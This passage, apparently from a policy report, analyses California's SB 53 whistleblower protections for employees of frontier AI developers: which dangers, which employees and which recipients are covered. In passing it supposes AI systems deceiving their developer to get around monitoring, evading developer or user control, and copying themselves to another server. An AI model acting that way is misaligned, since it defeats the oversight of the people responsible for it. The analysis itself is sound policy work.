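The same chapter lists the substantive changes to the report. Only one is about whistleblowers, and it adds a reference to protections for people who are not employees. The list doesn't identify the new wording, but it is probably some or all of the passage on contractors and third parties, the only place where Section 3.3 discusses covering them. If so, the revision introduced both the possibility of broader coverage and an argument against it, because that passage also warns about cost.

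Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold, two researchers at LawAI, left the best record of what the group could have changed. Their comments, submitted in a personal capacity on the last day, welcomed the whistleblower section and proposed three changes, with suggested wording for each (Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*).

#### Risk without a broken company policy

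The draft, like the final report, described actions that pose a risk and "violate company policies" without breaking the law. Bullock and Arnold worried that readers would take this as a recommendation to protect employees only when a company had broken its own policy. They called this a "highly unusual limitation" and thought it would reward companies for having weaker policies, because the stricter a company's safety policies were, the more grounds its employees would have for protected reports.

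Two companies might release equally dangerous models that help novices make pathogens, when only one had promised to hold such models back. Under a law tied to company policy, only an engineer at that company could safely report the release.

Bullock and Arnold asked the Working Group to delete the reference to company policies or clarify that it was not a condition. They also suggested quoting the Whistleblower Protection Act, which protects a federal employee who reasonably believes that a disclosure shows "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". This suggestion would have been easy to adopt because the Working Group had organised its whole discussion around the act.

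The final report makes neither change. It still pairs risk with the violation of company policies, and it doesn't quote the act's language about danger. The policy violation is most naturally read as only an example, because the next sentence refers to a "broader range of activities" without mentioning company policies. Bullock and Arnold themselves said only that the draft "seems to suggest" a limit, though a few more words would have removed the doubt.

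The ambiguity did little damage in California, because SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic risk does not depend on whether the company broke a policy, and it uses almost the same phrase about danger as the federal act. SB 53 also changed the status of the report's example, so Section 1102.5 now protects employees who report that a large frontier developer has broken its own published framework. The incentive that worried Bullock and Arnold partly remains, since a company can still write a framework with few firm commitments, which would leave an employee outside the safety team with less to report under Section 1102.5.

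#### California's own whistleblower statute

Bullock and Arnold also noticed that the draft never mentioned Section 1102.5, even though it had a passage on existing protections. They offered a one-sentence summary of the statute, which covers both public and private employees. Without it, they argued, lawmakers might pass an AI law that protected the same reports. A new statute would be redundant unless it added something, such as protection for reports of serious but legal dangers.

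The Working Group did not add the sentence, and the final report doesn't mention Section 1102.5, California's main general whistleblower statute. This is the hardest of the omissions to defend. The passage begins by citing an order from Newsom on using existing authority, but then compares protections for public and private employees only in general terms. Its claim that private employees generally have weaker protection may be right for the United States as a whole, but it could easily mislead a California legislator, because Section 1102.5 covers both groups. In a later post about a federal bill, LawAI described Section 1102.5 as the most important existing protection for whistleblowers at frontier AI companies.

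The omission also weakened the report's argument, because the strongest reason for a new law was that Section 1102.5 did not cover reports of dangers that broke no law. Section 3.3 states that many whistleblower laws have this kind of gap, but does not mention that California's is one of them.

#### An office to receive the reports

In the third comment, Bullock and Arnold proposed a secure, government-run hotline or office for disclosures about AI, with procedures for receiving, sharing and acting on them. They thought this was perhaps even more important than protection from retaliation. They argued that it would give companies less reason to fear trade secret leaks, make whistleblowers more confident that someone would use their information, and help the state respond faster. Without such an office, they expected that nobody would be clearly responsible for a warning, and that officials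 might ignore it or fail to pass it on.

The final report keeps the draft's general sentence about the value of a clear process, which Bullock and Arnold had quoted, but does not mention a hotline or propose an office. The Working Group may have thought these too specific for a report about principles, but they would have fitted well with its other proposals. The report's discussion of incident reporting describes how NASA collects confidential reports about aviation safety on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. Its discussion of trade secrets says that companies can share sensitive information with the government at little risk as long as the government can keep it secure, and an office with secure procedures is one way to do that.

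Some evidence suggests that employees would value a clear place to go. An insider at an American frontier company told the AI Whistleblower Initiative in an anonymous survey that they would not try to contact a regulator without knowing the right person or agency. The group has published only rephrased quotations and general findings from the survey, so readers can't tell how common this view is. The group does say that very few respondents trusted the government to handle a complex report quickly and knowledgeably. A hotline would give these employees someone to call, but they would also need to trust that person to understand technical evidence such as a test result.

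## Choosing which disclosures to protect when no law is broken

The Working Group suggested that lawmakers consider protecting reports about more than illegal acts, but it left open how much more. Employees need to know whether the law covers a report before they risk their jobs by making it. Legislators can protect only reports of illegal acts, or they can also protect reports of breaches of company policy, of any substantial and specific danger to the public, or of catastrophic dangers only. California chose the last option, and it also made some breaches of company policy illegal.

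### Four places to draw the line

A rule limited to illegal acts, like Section 1102.5, is the easiest to apply because the employee, the company and the court can all compare the company's conduct with the same legal text. It also fits federal trade secret law. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, according to LawAI's guide to designing whistleblower legislation. An employee who uses secret test results to report a danger that breaks no law does not have that immunity. SB 53 does not address trade secret lawsuits against employees, although a court might treat such a lawsuit as retaliation.

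The drawback is that the rule protects few safety warnings in an industry with few safety rules. Court-made law might fill some of the gap. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, argues that AI employees in California already have significant rights under the court-made rule against firings that offend public policy. LawAI is more cautious, saying that even a lawyer often can't predict whether such a rule will cover a particular whistleblower, which makes the rule unreliable for someone deciding whether to report.

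A law could also protect reports that a company has broken its own safety policy. An employee can identify such a breach almost as easily as a breach of law, since the company has written the policy down. But such a law would reward companies for promising less, as Bullock and Arnold had warned the Working Group.

Some existing laws directly protect disclosures about danger. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects civil servants who reasonably believe they are disclosing a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Illinois's law uses almost the same phrase for employees in every industry and requires only a "good faith belief", so it protects a sincere employee even if her evidence is weak. New York's law requires a reasonable belief and covers significant harm to even one person, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

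Laws older than SB 53 protect reports about safety practices that may be legal, although State Senator Scott Wiener said SB 53 was the first he knew of to do so. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* cites federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, and California's own law for health care, where staff can report unsafe conditions that may not violate any law.

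The danger standard suits a new technology because nobody has to predict which dangers will matter. Its weakness is that "substantial" has no numerical threshold, so two competent researchers could disagree about whether the same test result meets the standard. This was CalChamber's objection to protecting disclosures about anything beyond illegal acts.

A catastrophic threshold covers only the worst outcomes, so it excludes most ordinary disagreements and fits the purpose of a law about catastrophic risk. But it also excludes dangers that almost anyone would want to hear about, such as a model that could help someone kill 30 people. And it replaces a vague word with a number that an employee may be unable to calculate.

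### How the wording changed from SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 would have protected an employee who had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law" (California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024)). Critical harm included mass casualties from weapons or cyberattacks, though the bill set no threshold for "mass". It also included "other grave harms" of comparable severity, so employees could still report dangers that the drafters had not thought of.

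The protection for reports of danger mattered less in SB 1047 than it does in SB 53. SB 1047 also banned the release of models that posed such a danger, so an employee who reported one would usually have been reporting a violation. SB 53 has no such ban, so when a company knowingly releases a dangerous model and is honest about it, an employee who reports the danger may have no other protection.

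SB 53 began with a narrower definition, and the legislature changed it several times.

| Text | Scale of harm | Which cyberattacks count | One incident only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Mass casualties or, except for weapons, at least $500 million in damage | Attacks on critical infrastructure that the model conducts or gives precise instructions for | No |
| SB 53, February and March 2025 | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Any | No |
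| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | The same | Any that the model conducts or assists in | One incident, scheme or course of conduct |
| SB 53, 5 September 2025, as enacted | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Only those the model conducts with no meaningful human oversight | Yes |

The first detailed version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) called the danger a "critical risk" and dropped SB 1047's category for other grave harms. LawAI criticized this version in a guide, with the example of a model that gives excellent advice on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. An employee who reported the model would probably have had no protection, because conventional explosives were not on the bill's list.

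In July, the bill's term became "catastrophic risk", and the bill required the developer's activities to "materially contribute" to the harm rather than "result in" it. The new standard is easier to meet, because a person who uses a model to build a weapon is also a cause of the deaths. By 2 September, the threshold had fallen from 100 people to 50, which widened the protection again.

Most of the September changes narrowed the bill instead. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the narrower definitions and new exemptions among the changes that the bill's authors made "to address opposition concerns". The legislature does not publish who requests an amendment, and Wiener's office declined to name the groups involved when the San Francisco Public Press asked. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that AI companies had pressed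 Wiener's team about trade secrets and bad publicity. Gandhi's account explains why companies wanted a narrower law, but not who proposed specific changes, such as leaving out cyberattacks that a person directs.

### What Section 1107.1 requires

Section 1107.1(a)(1) covers a report if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that it shows a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk. A court could decide a case on almost any one of these requirements.

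#### Reasonable cause

Suppose the engineer who found the pathogen risk had tested 100 novices on one difficult step in making a pathogen. Of the 50 who used the model, 34 succeeded, compared with 4 of the 50 who had only a search engine. She needs a sound basis for believing that the danger exists, not proof that anyone will make the pathogen. These results would be a good start.

The law can protect covered employees who report a risk that has not yet harmed anyone, but some critics have described the test as stricter than that. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the Public Press that an employee needs "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The Public Press reported that employees are protected only if a problem has already caused injury or death, or if they predict a catastrophe. A table in the story goes further and lists reports made before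 harm occurs as "not protected". This confuses the definition of which employees are covered with the definition of what they can report. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm, but Section 1107.1 uses that list to decide which employees it covers.

#### A specific and substantial danger

The July text did not include this phrase and protected reports that a developer's activities "pose a catastrophic risk". The federal act requires an employee to show only a substantial and specific danger, while SB 53 also requires a catastrophic risk. A general fear that AI is advancing too fast would not qualify because it isn't specific.

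The phrase may also nullify part of the definition of catastrophic risk. A model that could steal $2 billion from banks on its own would pass the $1 billion threshold, but a theft that hurt nobody would be hard to call a danger to public health or safety. Read literally, the section would not protect an employee who reported such a model. A court might avoid that result, since SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally.

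#### More than 50 people or $1 billion

SB 53 requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but defines neither word. Its threshold is based on the size of the possible harm rather than the expected harm. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths, which is 10 expected deaths, could therefore qualify if a court thought the chance was material, while a near certainty of 40 deaths, with nobody else seriously hurt, could not.

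The most natural reading counts deaths and serious injuries together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough, but a total of exactly 50 would not. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count towards the $1 billion property threshold.

#### A single incident

The harm must arise from one incident. LawAI notes that this could exclude a model that threatens hundreds of lives through separate channels and at different times. If one attacker used a model's advice to release a chemical agent in six cities over a month, killing ten people in each, 60 people would die. The July text would probably have covered this as a single "scheme". Under the enacted text, the company could argue that there were six incidents, each too small to qualify.

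#### Three kinds of conduct

The incident must involve a model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
- evading the control of its developer or user

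The enacted law covers a model that obeys a human criminal if the model helps with biological weapons, but not if it carries out a cyberattack. Its list still omits conventional explosives, and LawAI's example would probably not qualify under it either.

#### The exclusions

SB 53 excludes risks from information that the public could already find "in a substantially similar form" without using a foundation model. This is sensible, since a model that repeats published information adds little danger. But it gives the engineer's company an obvious defence, because scientists have published a great deal about pathogens. Her comparison with the search engine group would help her answer that defence, as it suggests that the model offers novices something they could not easily find elsewhere.

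A second exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The third covers lawful activity of the federal government. Luskin objects that lawful government activity can still be deadly, citing atomic bomb tests in Nevada. That is a strong objection to the policy, though it's unclear how far the exclusion reaches. A developer that sells a model to a federal agency is engaged in its own activity as well as supporting the government's, and SB 53 has no rule for separating the two.

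A company's other duties under SB 53 mostly concern frontier models, but the Labor Code's definition of catastrophic risk refers to any "foundation model". An employee of a frontier developer can therefore report such a risk from one of its smaller models. The definition also covers development, storage and internal use, so the employee would not have to wait for a release.

### When a broken safety policy becomes a broken law

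The Working Group's example of an ignored safety policy is largely out of date for large frontier developers, because SB 53 makes breaking their published frameworks a violation of state law. Any employee can therefore report it under Section 1102.5, a right that the text in AGORA expressly preserves.

Under this route, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company broke its framework, which she can often show by comparing the document with what happened. She does not need to show that the model is dangerous, and her disclosure does not have to involve a minimum number of deaths or a listed weapon.

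LawAI lists other violations that employees can report in the same way. A company might leave required information out of a transparency report, make a material change to its framework without publishing a justification, or fail to report a critical safety incident on time. Most of these incidents involve actual harm, but an incident also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An employee who learned that her company had kept such an incident from the state could report it even though nobody had been hurt.

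The weakness is that the company writes its own rules. SB 53 requires the framework to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it defines dangerous capabilities and reviews its safeguards before release, but sets no minimum standard for any of them. An employee can report a company for skipping a particular test it promised to run before every release, but has very little to report if the company promised only to test "as appropriate."

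A company can also change its framework, and it has 30 days to publish a material change and the reason for it. If it dropped a promised test on 1 March and released a model on 2 March, an employee might have no clear violation to report until the end of the month. The company would still have to explain the change publicly, which it did not have to do before SB 53.

This route also doesn't deal well with newly discovered risks. Ganz and Koch point out in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that a company that discovers a new risk in a model already in public use has no duty to report the details or update its published assessment until harm has occurred. Unless the company breaks a promise or misleads people, its silence is legal. An employee then has only the narrow protection for reports of catastrophic danger.

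### Four disclosures under both routes

The employees in these examples all work on safety at a large frontier developer and report to the state Attorney General. The outcome of each example therefore depends only on what the employee reports.

#### A risk of about 40 deaths

Testers find that a model gives expert-level help with making a nerve agent. They estimate that an attack on a crowded room would kill about 40 people.

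If 40 is the total number of people who would be killed or seriously hurt, the report falls short of the threshold. But nerve agents also injure survivors, so if 40 counts only deaths, 11 serious injuries would bring the total to 51. The estimate is also uncertain. If the testers thought an attack had a one in five chance of harming more than 50 people, the employee could argue that this was a foreseeable and material risk, even though their best guess was below the threshold. She would have a decent case, but her legal protection would depend on how a court interpreted "material."

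The framework might help her. If it commits the company to holding back any model that gives expert-level help with chemical weapons, releasing this one is a violation, whatever the number of casualties. If its commitments cover only risks that meet SB 53's definition, her protection again depends on that number. New York's standard would probably cover her report regardless of the number.

#### A skipped test

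A company promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model for ten days before release, but it skips the test to launch on time.

The employee probably can't use the protection for reports of danger. Without the test, nobody knows whether the model is dangerous, so she has no evidence of a specific danger. Section 1102.5 still protects her because the company broke a clear promise in its framework, and it would protect her even if later tests showed that the model was harmless.

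This result depends on the company's size and the wording of its promise. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million does not have to follow a framework, so skipping a test is still legal unless the company misleads people about it. A large developer that had promised only that it would "normally" use outside biologists could say that this launch was an exception.

#### A cyberattack directed by a person

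Internal tests show that a model could help a criminal gang shut down hospital computers across a region. The testers estimate that one attack would cause 300 deaths and $3 billion in damage. The gang would choose the targets and direct the model throughout.

The harm is six times the threshold for deaths and three times the threshold for damage, but the report still probably doesn't qualify for protection. A person is supervising the model, so the attack is not the kind of cyberattack that SB 53 covers. The employee could argue that the model evaded its developer's control because the gang had to defeat its safeguards. That argument is weak, because the gang got around the developer and the model did what its user wanted. She would have a better argument if the gang only gave the first order and the model then ran the attack alone.

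Both of the earlier SB 53 definitions in the table would have covered this attack. The framework route is also uncertain, because SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks. The company may have promised to restrict models with strong hacking abilities, but it could argue that its promise about attacks directed by people was voluntary and that breaking it was not illegal. This is the most troubling of the four results because the danger is very large and the reason for excluding it has little to do with how much the public needs to know.

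#### A false safety statement

A company announces that its new model does not significantly help novices make pathogens. One of its engineers knows that 34 of the 50 novices who used the model succeeded at a difficult step.

Her test results might support a report of catastrophic danger, but she doesn't need to make that claim. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so she can report the announcement as a violation of law without showing how many people the model might harm. The statement must still be about the kind of risk that SB 53 covers, so a false claim about conventional explosives would probably fall outside the ban.

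The company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. This might apply, for example, if its press office had seen only an earlier test in which no novice succeeded. The defence might protect the company from a penalty, but it would not necessarily remove the engineer's protection. If she had no reason to know about the earlier test, she could still have had reasonable cause to believe the company was breaking the law. A trivial error, such as announcing 102 participants instead of 100, would not be material.

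### Whether the threshold is worth its cost

LawAI worries that the catastrophic threshold will have a "chilling effect", with employees staying silent about reportable concerns because they can't tell whether they qualify for protection. AI risks are new and uncertain, and the harm one could cause is extremely difficult to estimate. Luskin adds that companies will use every undefined phrase to argue for a narrower reading in court. She notes that the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal financial regulation law, has no monetary threshold for protection from retaliation.

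The nerve agent example suggests that the number is a smaller problem than it seems, since an uncertain estimate can still show a material risk of more than 50 casualties. Timing is a bigger problem for employees, because they have to judge whether their belief is reasonable before they report, while a court judges it months or years later. A careful employee who is unsure will often say nothing or use the company's anonymous internal channel. SB 53 requires only good faith to use that channel, but LawAI points out that protection from retaliation still requires reasonable cause. If the company identified the employee and fired her, good faith alone would not give her a claim under Section 1107.1.

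Gandhi defends the narrower law. He told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people have access to the protections, the number who might use them unfairly "goes really high". He also said that his group took companies' concerns about trade secrets seriously. Even LawAI, which favours broader protection, accepts that a law covering every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring the rival's staff.

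A high threshold is a poor way to prevent leaks. Section 1107.1 protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not protect an employee who gives documents to a rival or a newspaper, however serious the risk. Covered employees' reports are also exempt from California's public records law. Telling the Attorney General about a risk of 40 deaths endangers trade secrets no more than reporting a risk of 60. LawAI proposes to protect trade secrets by limiting who may receive a report, which SB 53 already does.

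The concern about unfounded reports is stronger, because a broader standard would probably produce more reports, some of them wrong. The reasonable cause test would still deny protection to people with no evidence. Illinois and New York already protect reports of danger in every industry, so they are good places to look for the abuse Gandhi fears, but the story includes no example from either state. The critics' evidence is no better, since the chilling effect is also a prediction.

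On balance, the critics have the better argument, mainly because of the list of covered conduct. An employee can argue that an uncertain risk might harm more than 50 people, but the list leaves her little case for protection if a plainly enormous danger involves a human hacker or ordinary explosives. California could fix both problems by deleting the words "resulting from a catastrophic risk" from Section 1107.1(a)(1). The remaining standard would be almost identical to the one for federal civil servants, and the limits on who may receive a report would stay in place.

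## Choosing who is protected

Rewording Section 1107.1 to cover more dangers would help only the people the section protects. A legislature can protect safety staff alone, protect every employee, or add contractors, advisers, outside evaluators and former employees. SB 1047 covered all employees and many outsiders. SB 53 started with similar coverage, but the final version protects only some employees when the danger they report doesn't involve a violation of law.

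### Safety staff, all employees or a wider circle

A law that protects only safety staff should produce well-informed reports. LawAI counts this as an advantage of SB 53, because the people who handle serious risks are probably best placed to assess them. Such a law also reduces the number of people who can take confidential information outside the company.

But each company decides who works on safety. OpenAI, for example, has disbanded the team that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led. If a company breaks up such a team and moves its members to product work, fewer employees can safely report a danger, even though the danger may have grown. A company with no safety staff might have almost nobody who qualifies for protection.

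If the law protects all employees, most people will know whether they are covered. It would also protect someone who finds a danger by accident, such as a programmer fixing a billing system who notices that a model has copied itself to another server. More people could then make mistaken reports, though they would still need reasonable cause for their beliefs.

The Working Group reasoned that protecting contractors and other third parties as well could bring more accountability, but with more drawbacks. The gain in accountability could be large because contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to the San Francisco Public Press. LawAI notes that frontier companies often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its flaws). The drawbacks include the need for extra reporting channels and the risk of disclosures by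 outside testers. Companies have some reason to be more nervous about these than about disclosures by their own staff, because an outside tester may also work for a rival developer.

### From SB 1047 to "covered employee"

The California Legislature's *SB 1047* defined "employee" unusually broadly. The definition covered corporate officers and employees in any job, but it covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers only if they were "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical harm". The bill also barred a developer's contractors from retaliating against their own staff. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo supported the bill partly because of its whistleblower protections, including those for contractors.

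When the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed SB 53 in April 2025, the bill protected a developer's employees whatever their role. The Public Press reports that early drafts also covered contractors, board members and corporate officers.

The July version had a separate clause for organisations that helped a developer assess or manage catastrophic risk, and for their staff. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary, a developer could not use a contract or policy to stop these organisations or their staff from going to the Attorney General or a federal authority. The summary mentions no ban on retaliation in this clause, so a developer might still have been free to drop an auditor whose report it disliked.

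An Assembly analysis of the 2 September version of SB 53 still described protections for "employees and contractors". Three days later, amendments limited the protection to a "covered employee", which the enacted text in AGORA defines as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". SB 1047 had used a similar phrase to limit which outsiders it protected, but SB 53 applied the limit to employees and excluded outsiders altogether.

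Legislators had a week to review the changes, which were so large that the bill went back to the Assembly committee on 8 September. At the hearing on 11 September, the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, allowed each side two witnesses with two minutes each, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The committee approved the bill 12 to 1 that day, according to LegiScan, and the full Assembly passed it the next day.

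The committee's analyst warned that third parties, "such as red-teamers or auditors", would have no protection. But the committee's list of recent changes mentions only the removal of contractors. It omits the arguably bigger change, which was that most employees had also lost protection for reporting dangers. Members could find the new definition in the summary of the bill.

### Who asked for the change

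Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for the new definition. The Assembly committee's reference to "opposition concerns" was about the September amendments as a whole. In their letter, CalChamber and its allies objected to a special whistleblower rule for one industry, but the published extract does not mention contractors or job roles. They were responding to the text as amended on 5 September, so the letter can't show what they had asked for earlier.

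The Public Press investigation, published on 29 December 2025, gives the fullest account. Sunny Gandhi of Encode said that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team. He defended the result as a balance between protecting the public and the companies' wish not to be "dragged in public or in private because of whistleblowers". He also worried about too many people having access to the protections, which would explain a limit on who qualifies, but he did not name a company that had asked for one.

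Wiener said soon after the bill passed that he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and his office would not name the organisations involved. But his staff acknowledged that he had talked with TechNet, a trade group, before the vote, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". According to a Politico story cited by the Public Press, Wiener had also written to several AI companies over the summer asking for suggestions.

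These contacts gave companies plenty of chances to ask for a narrower definition, but they don't show that any particular company did. The Public Press requested legislative records that might have shown whether one had. The Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener's office, citing an exemption that allowed but did not require it to withhold them. Industry pressure is the most likely explanation for the change, but it is still unknown who wrote the wording.

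The Signals Network, a whistleblower charity that had supported an early draft, told the Public Press that the narrowing was "concerning". At an event in November 2025, Wiener said he had no plans to update the law. A reporter there asked him whether it protects employees who report a danger before any harm occurs, and he answered, "I think it would be before or after." This is correct for covered employees who report a catastrophic danger, though the Public Press story presents his answer as a sign that he did not know his own bill well.

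The investigation's reporting on the amendments is valuable, but it overstates how firm the Working Group's advice was and how narrow the law was. It says the group recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties, but the group only set out the considerations on each side. Its comparison table lists only employees "in a narrow safety role" as protected under SB 53, omitting everyone else's right to report violations of the law.

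### Two tiers of employees

Section 1107.1 protects covered employees who report violations of SB 53's rules for developers or a catastrophic danger, even if the danger breaks no law. Other employees have only Section 1102.5, which protects reports of violations but not of dangers that break no law.

Suppose a safety evaluator and a billing programmer at the same frontier developer both read test results showing that a new model could help someone kill thousands of people. The company releases the model legally, both employees send the results to the Attorney General, and the company fires them both. The evaluator has a claim under Section 1107.1, but the programmer probably has no claim under either section. If the release had broken the company's published framework, both would have a claim.

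The gap between the tiers is wider at frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less. These developers do not have to follow a framework, so their employees have fewer violations to report.

The reasonable cause test in Section 1107.1 applies only to what an employee reports. If she reasonably believes that she is a covered employee and a court later disagrees, the section does not protect her.

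### Two readings of "responsible for"

LawAI thinks a court may have to choose between a narrow and a broad reading of the definition. The narrow reading covers only a company's safety team, or perhaps only the members who deal with catastrophic risks, while the broad reading could cover a substantial share of the company's staff.

Good arguments support the narrow reading. "Responsible for" suggests a duty that the company has assigned, whereas SB 1047 used the looser phrase "involved with" for outsiders. The legislature also replaced a bill that protected all employees, and a definition that covered nearly everyone would undo that change. And SB 53 expressly preserves the rights of employees "who are not covered employees", which suggests that its drafters expected quite a few employees to fall outside the definition.

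SB 53's definition of a covered employee does not mention a team, job title or main duties. Someone who only manages a risk that others have assessed still qualifies. "Critical safety incident" has a wider meaning in the Labor Code than in the rest of SB 53. It includes the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, if the theft leads to a loss of property. Many people at an AI company help to prevent such theft. Courts must interpret SB 53 liberally, and LawAI thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way are probably covered.

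The broad reading fits the text better, as long as it doesn't cover every employee. A court could ask whether reducing one of these risks is part of an employee's job, even a small part. That test would give "responsible" some meaning and still exclude recruiters and most salespeople.

Until a court decides, an employee may have to guess whether the law protects them. Luskin expects the law's many qualifications to make litigation expensive and slow, which favours the company because it can usually afford a long lawsuit.

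A company could remove much of the doubt about who is covered by notifying employees individually. SB 53 requires frontier developers to tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by sending each of them a written notice every year. An employee who receives a personal notice has good evidence that the company considers her covered, but a displayed notice is much weaker evidence because it doesn't identify the employees it applies to.

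### Six people at one developer

The table shows whether each of six people could safely report to the Attorney General. All of them work, or used to work, for the same large frontier developer in California.

| Person | Legal but catastrophic danger, narrow reading | Legal but catastrophic danger, broad reading | Violation of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity evaluator | Protected | Protected | Protected |
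| Information security engineer | Probably not | Protected | Protected |
| Pretraining researcher | Not protected | Depends on her duties | Protected |
| Policy writer | Probably not | Probably protected | Protected |
| Contract red-teamer | Not protected | Not protected | Probably not |
| Former employee who reports after leaving | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |

A biosecurity evaluator, such as the engineer who tested the 100 novices, qualifies under any reading of the law. The job is to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, which means assessing the risk of a critical safety incident.

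LawAI uses the information security engineer to show how far the broad reading could go. He protects the company's model weights from theft, and a theft that causes a loss of property is a critical safety incident. If he qualifies as a covered employee, he can report any catastrophic danger he learns about, including one from biological weapons, because Section 1107.1 does not limit covered employees to reporting dangers in their own field.

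A pretraining researcher works on the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. She may be among the first to see that the model has a dangerous ability, but her job is to make it more capable. She has a better case for protection if her duties include a safety task, such as removing papers about pathogens from the training data. Otherwise, she could give her evidence to a covered colleague, who could report it to the Attorney General. The colleague would be protected, but the company could still punish the researcher for sharing the evidence.

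The policy writer drafts the company's frontier AI framework. She manages catastrophic risks under the broad reading, because she writes the rules for handling them, but under the narrow reading she only describes the safety team's work. The choice of reading matters less for her than for the researcher, because the problems she is most likely to notice are broken promises and misleading statements. These violate SB 53, so she can report them under Section 1102.5 whatever a court decides about her role.

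The contract red-teamer has almost no protection, because Section 1102.5 is also limited to employees. LawAI suggests that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that they are really an employee. A red-teamer employed by an outside testing firm might argue that she is covered because SB 53 defines a covered employee as "an employee" without saying whose. The bill's history counts heavily against this argument, because the legislature removed contractors and the committee's analyst understood this to exclude red-teamers.

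The exclusion of outside evaluators is the hardest to defend. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to summarise how far these evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. If a developer said that a firm had tested its model for ten days when the firm had only two, the testers would know the statement was false. But if they told the Attorney General and the developer cancelled their contract, SB 53 would give them no legal claim. SB 1047's definition of "employee" would have protected them, and it limited the risk of leaks by covering only outsiders who worked on serious risks.

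Complaints from former employees started the debate. Eight of the thirteen signatories of the Right to Warn letter had already left the companies they were writing about, but SB 53 does not mention former staff. An employee who reports a danger and then loses her job can use Section 1107.1, which was written for that situation. Someone who resigns and reports a month later has a weaker case, because the definition describes, in the present tense, a person who is responsible for risk.

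### Which companies are covered in late 2026

Section 1107.1 applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. SB 53 does not require the state to publish a list of them, and a developer might not reveal how much computing power it used to train a model. In January 2026, LawAI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. Those counts were minimums and are now out of date.

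Four companies very probably count as large frontier developers in December 2026:

- **OpenAI** was already on LawAI's list.
- **xAI** has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, as the International Business Times UK reported in November. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliated companies, and SpaceX earns far more than $500 million a year.
- **Anthropic** described itself as a frontier developer in its letter supporting SB 53, and it easily passes the revenue test.
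- **Google** also passes the revenue test. It competes with OpenAI and Anthropic to build the most capable models, so it has almost certainly crossed the computing threshold.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have more than enough revenue, so each is a large frontier developer if it has begun training a model above the threshold. A startup with too little revenue that has begun training such a model is a frontier developer, but not a large one. Its safety staff can still report catastrophic dangers under Section 1107.1.

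Employees of a company below the computing threshold cannot use the section, however dangerous its models are. CalChamber and its allies objected to SB 53's revenue test on similar grounds, pointing out that small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models. LawAI also notes that the protections apply only to people whose employment contracts come under California law, so a Google DeepMind researcher employed in London would normally have to rely on British law.

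SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Only the legislature can change them. The law does not require the department to review the definition of a covered employee.

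## Choosing where a report may go and what happens to it

An employee who has a covered job and reports a covered concern can still lose protection by telling the wrong person. A legislature can protect reports to managers, the board, government agencies, legislators, or the press and public. It also has to decide what the recipient must do next, since protected reports are of little use if nobody acts on them.

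### The case for each recipient

A manager is usually the quickest person to tell. If the engineer's test shows that a model helps novices make a pathogen, her manager may be able to delay the release the same day, and no secret leaves the company. But the manager may have approved the release, and can suppress the report without anyone else finding out.

The board can overrule managers, and Bommasani and colleagues gave it as an example of who might receive reports. But directors meet only occasionally and get most of their information from the executives they supervise. If Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his firing from OpenAI is accurate, an employee can also lose his job for writing to the board.

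A government agency doesn't profit from the model, and it can keep a report confidential. Confidentiality matters more in AI than in most industries because evidence of a danger can itself be dangerous. To prove her case, the engineer might have to hand over the prompts that got past the model's safeguards and the instructions the model produced. However, the agency needs the legal power to act on this evidence and staff who understand it.

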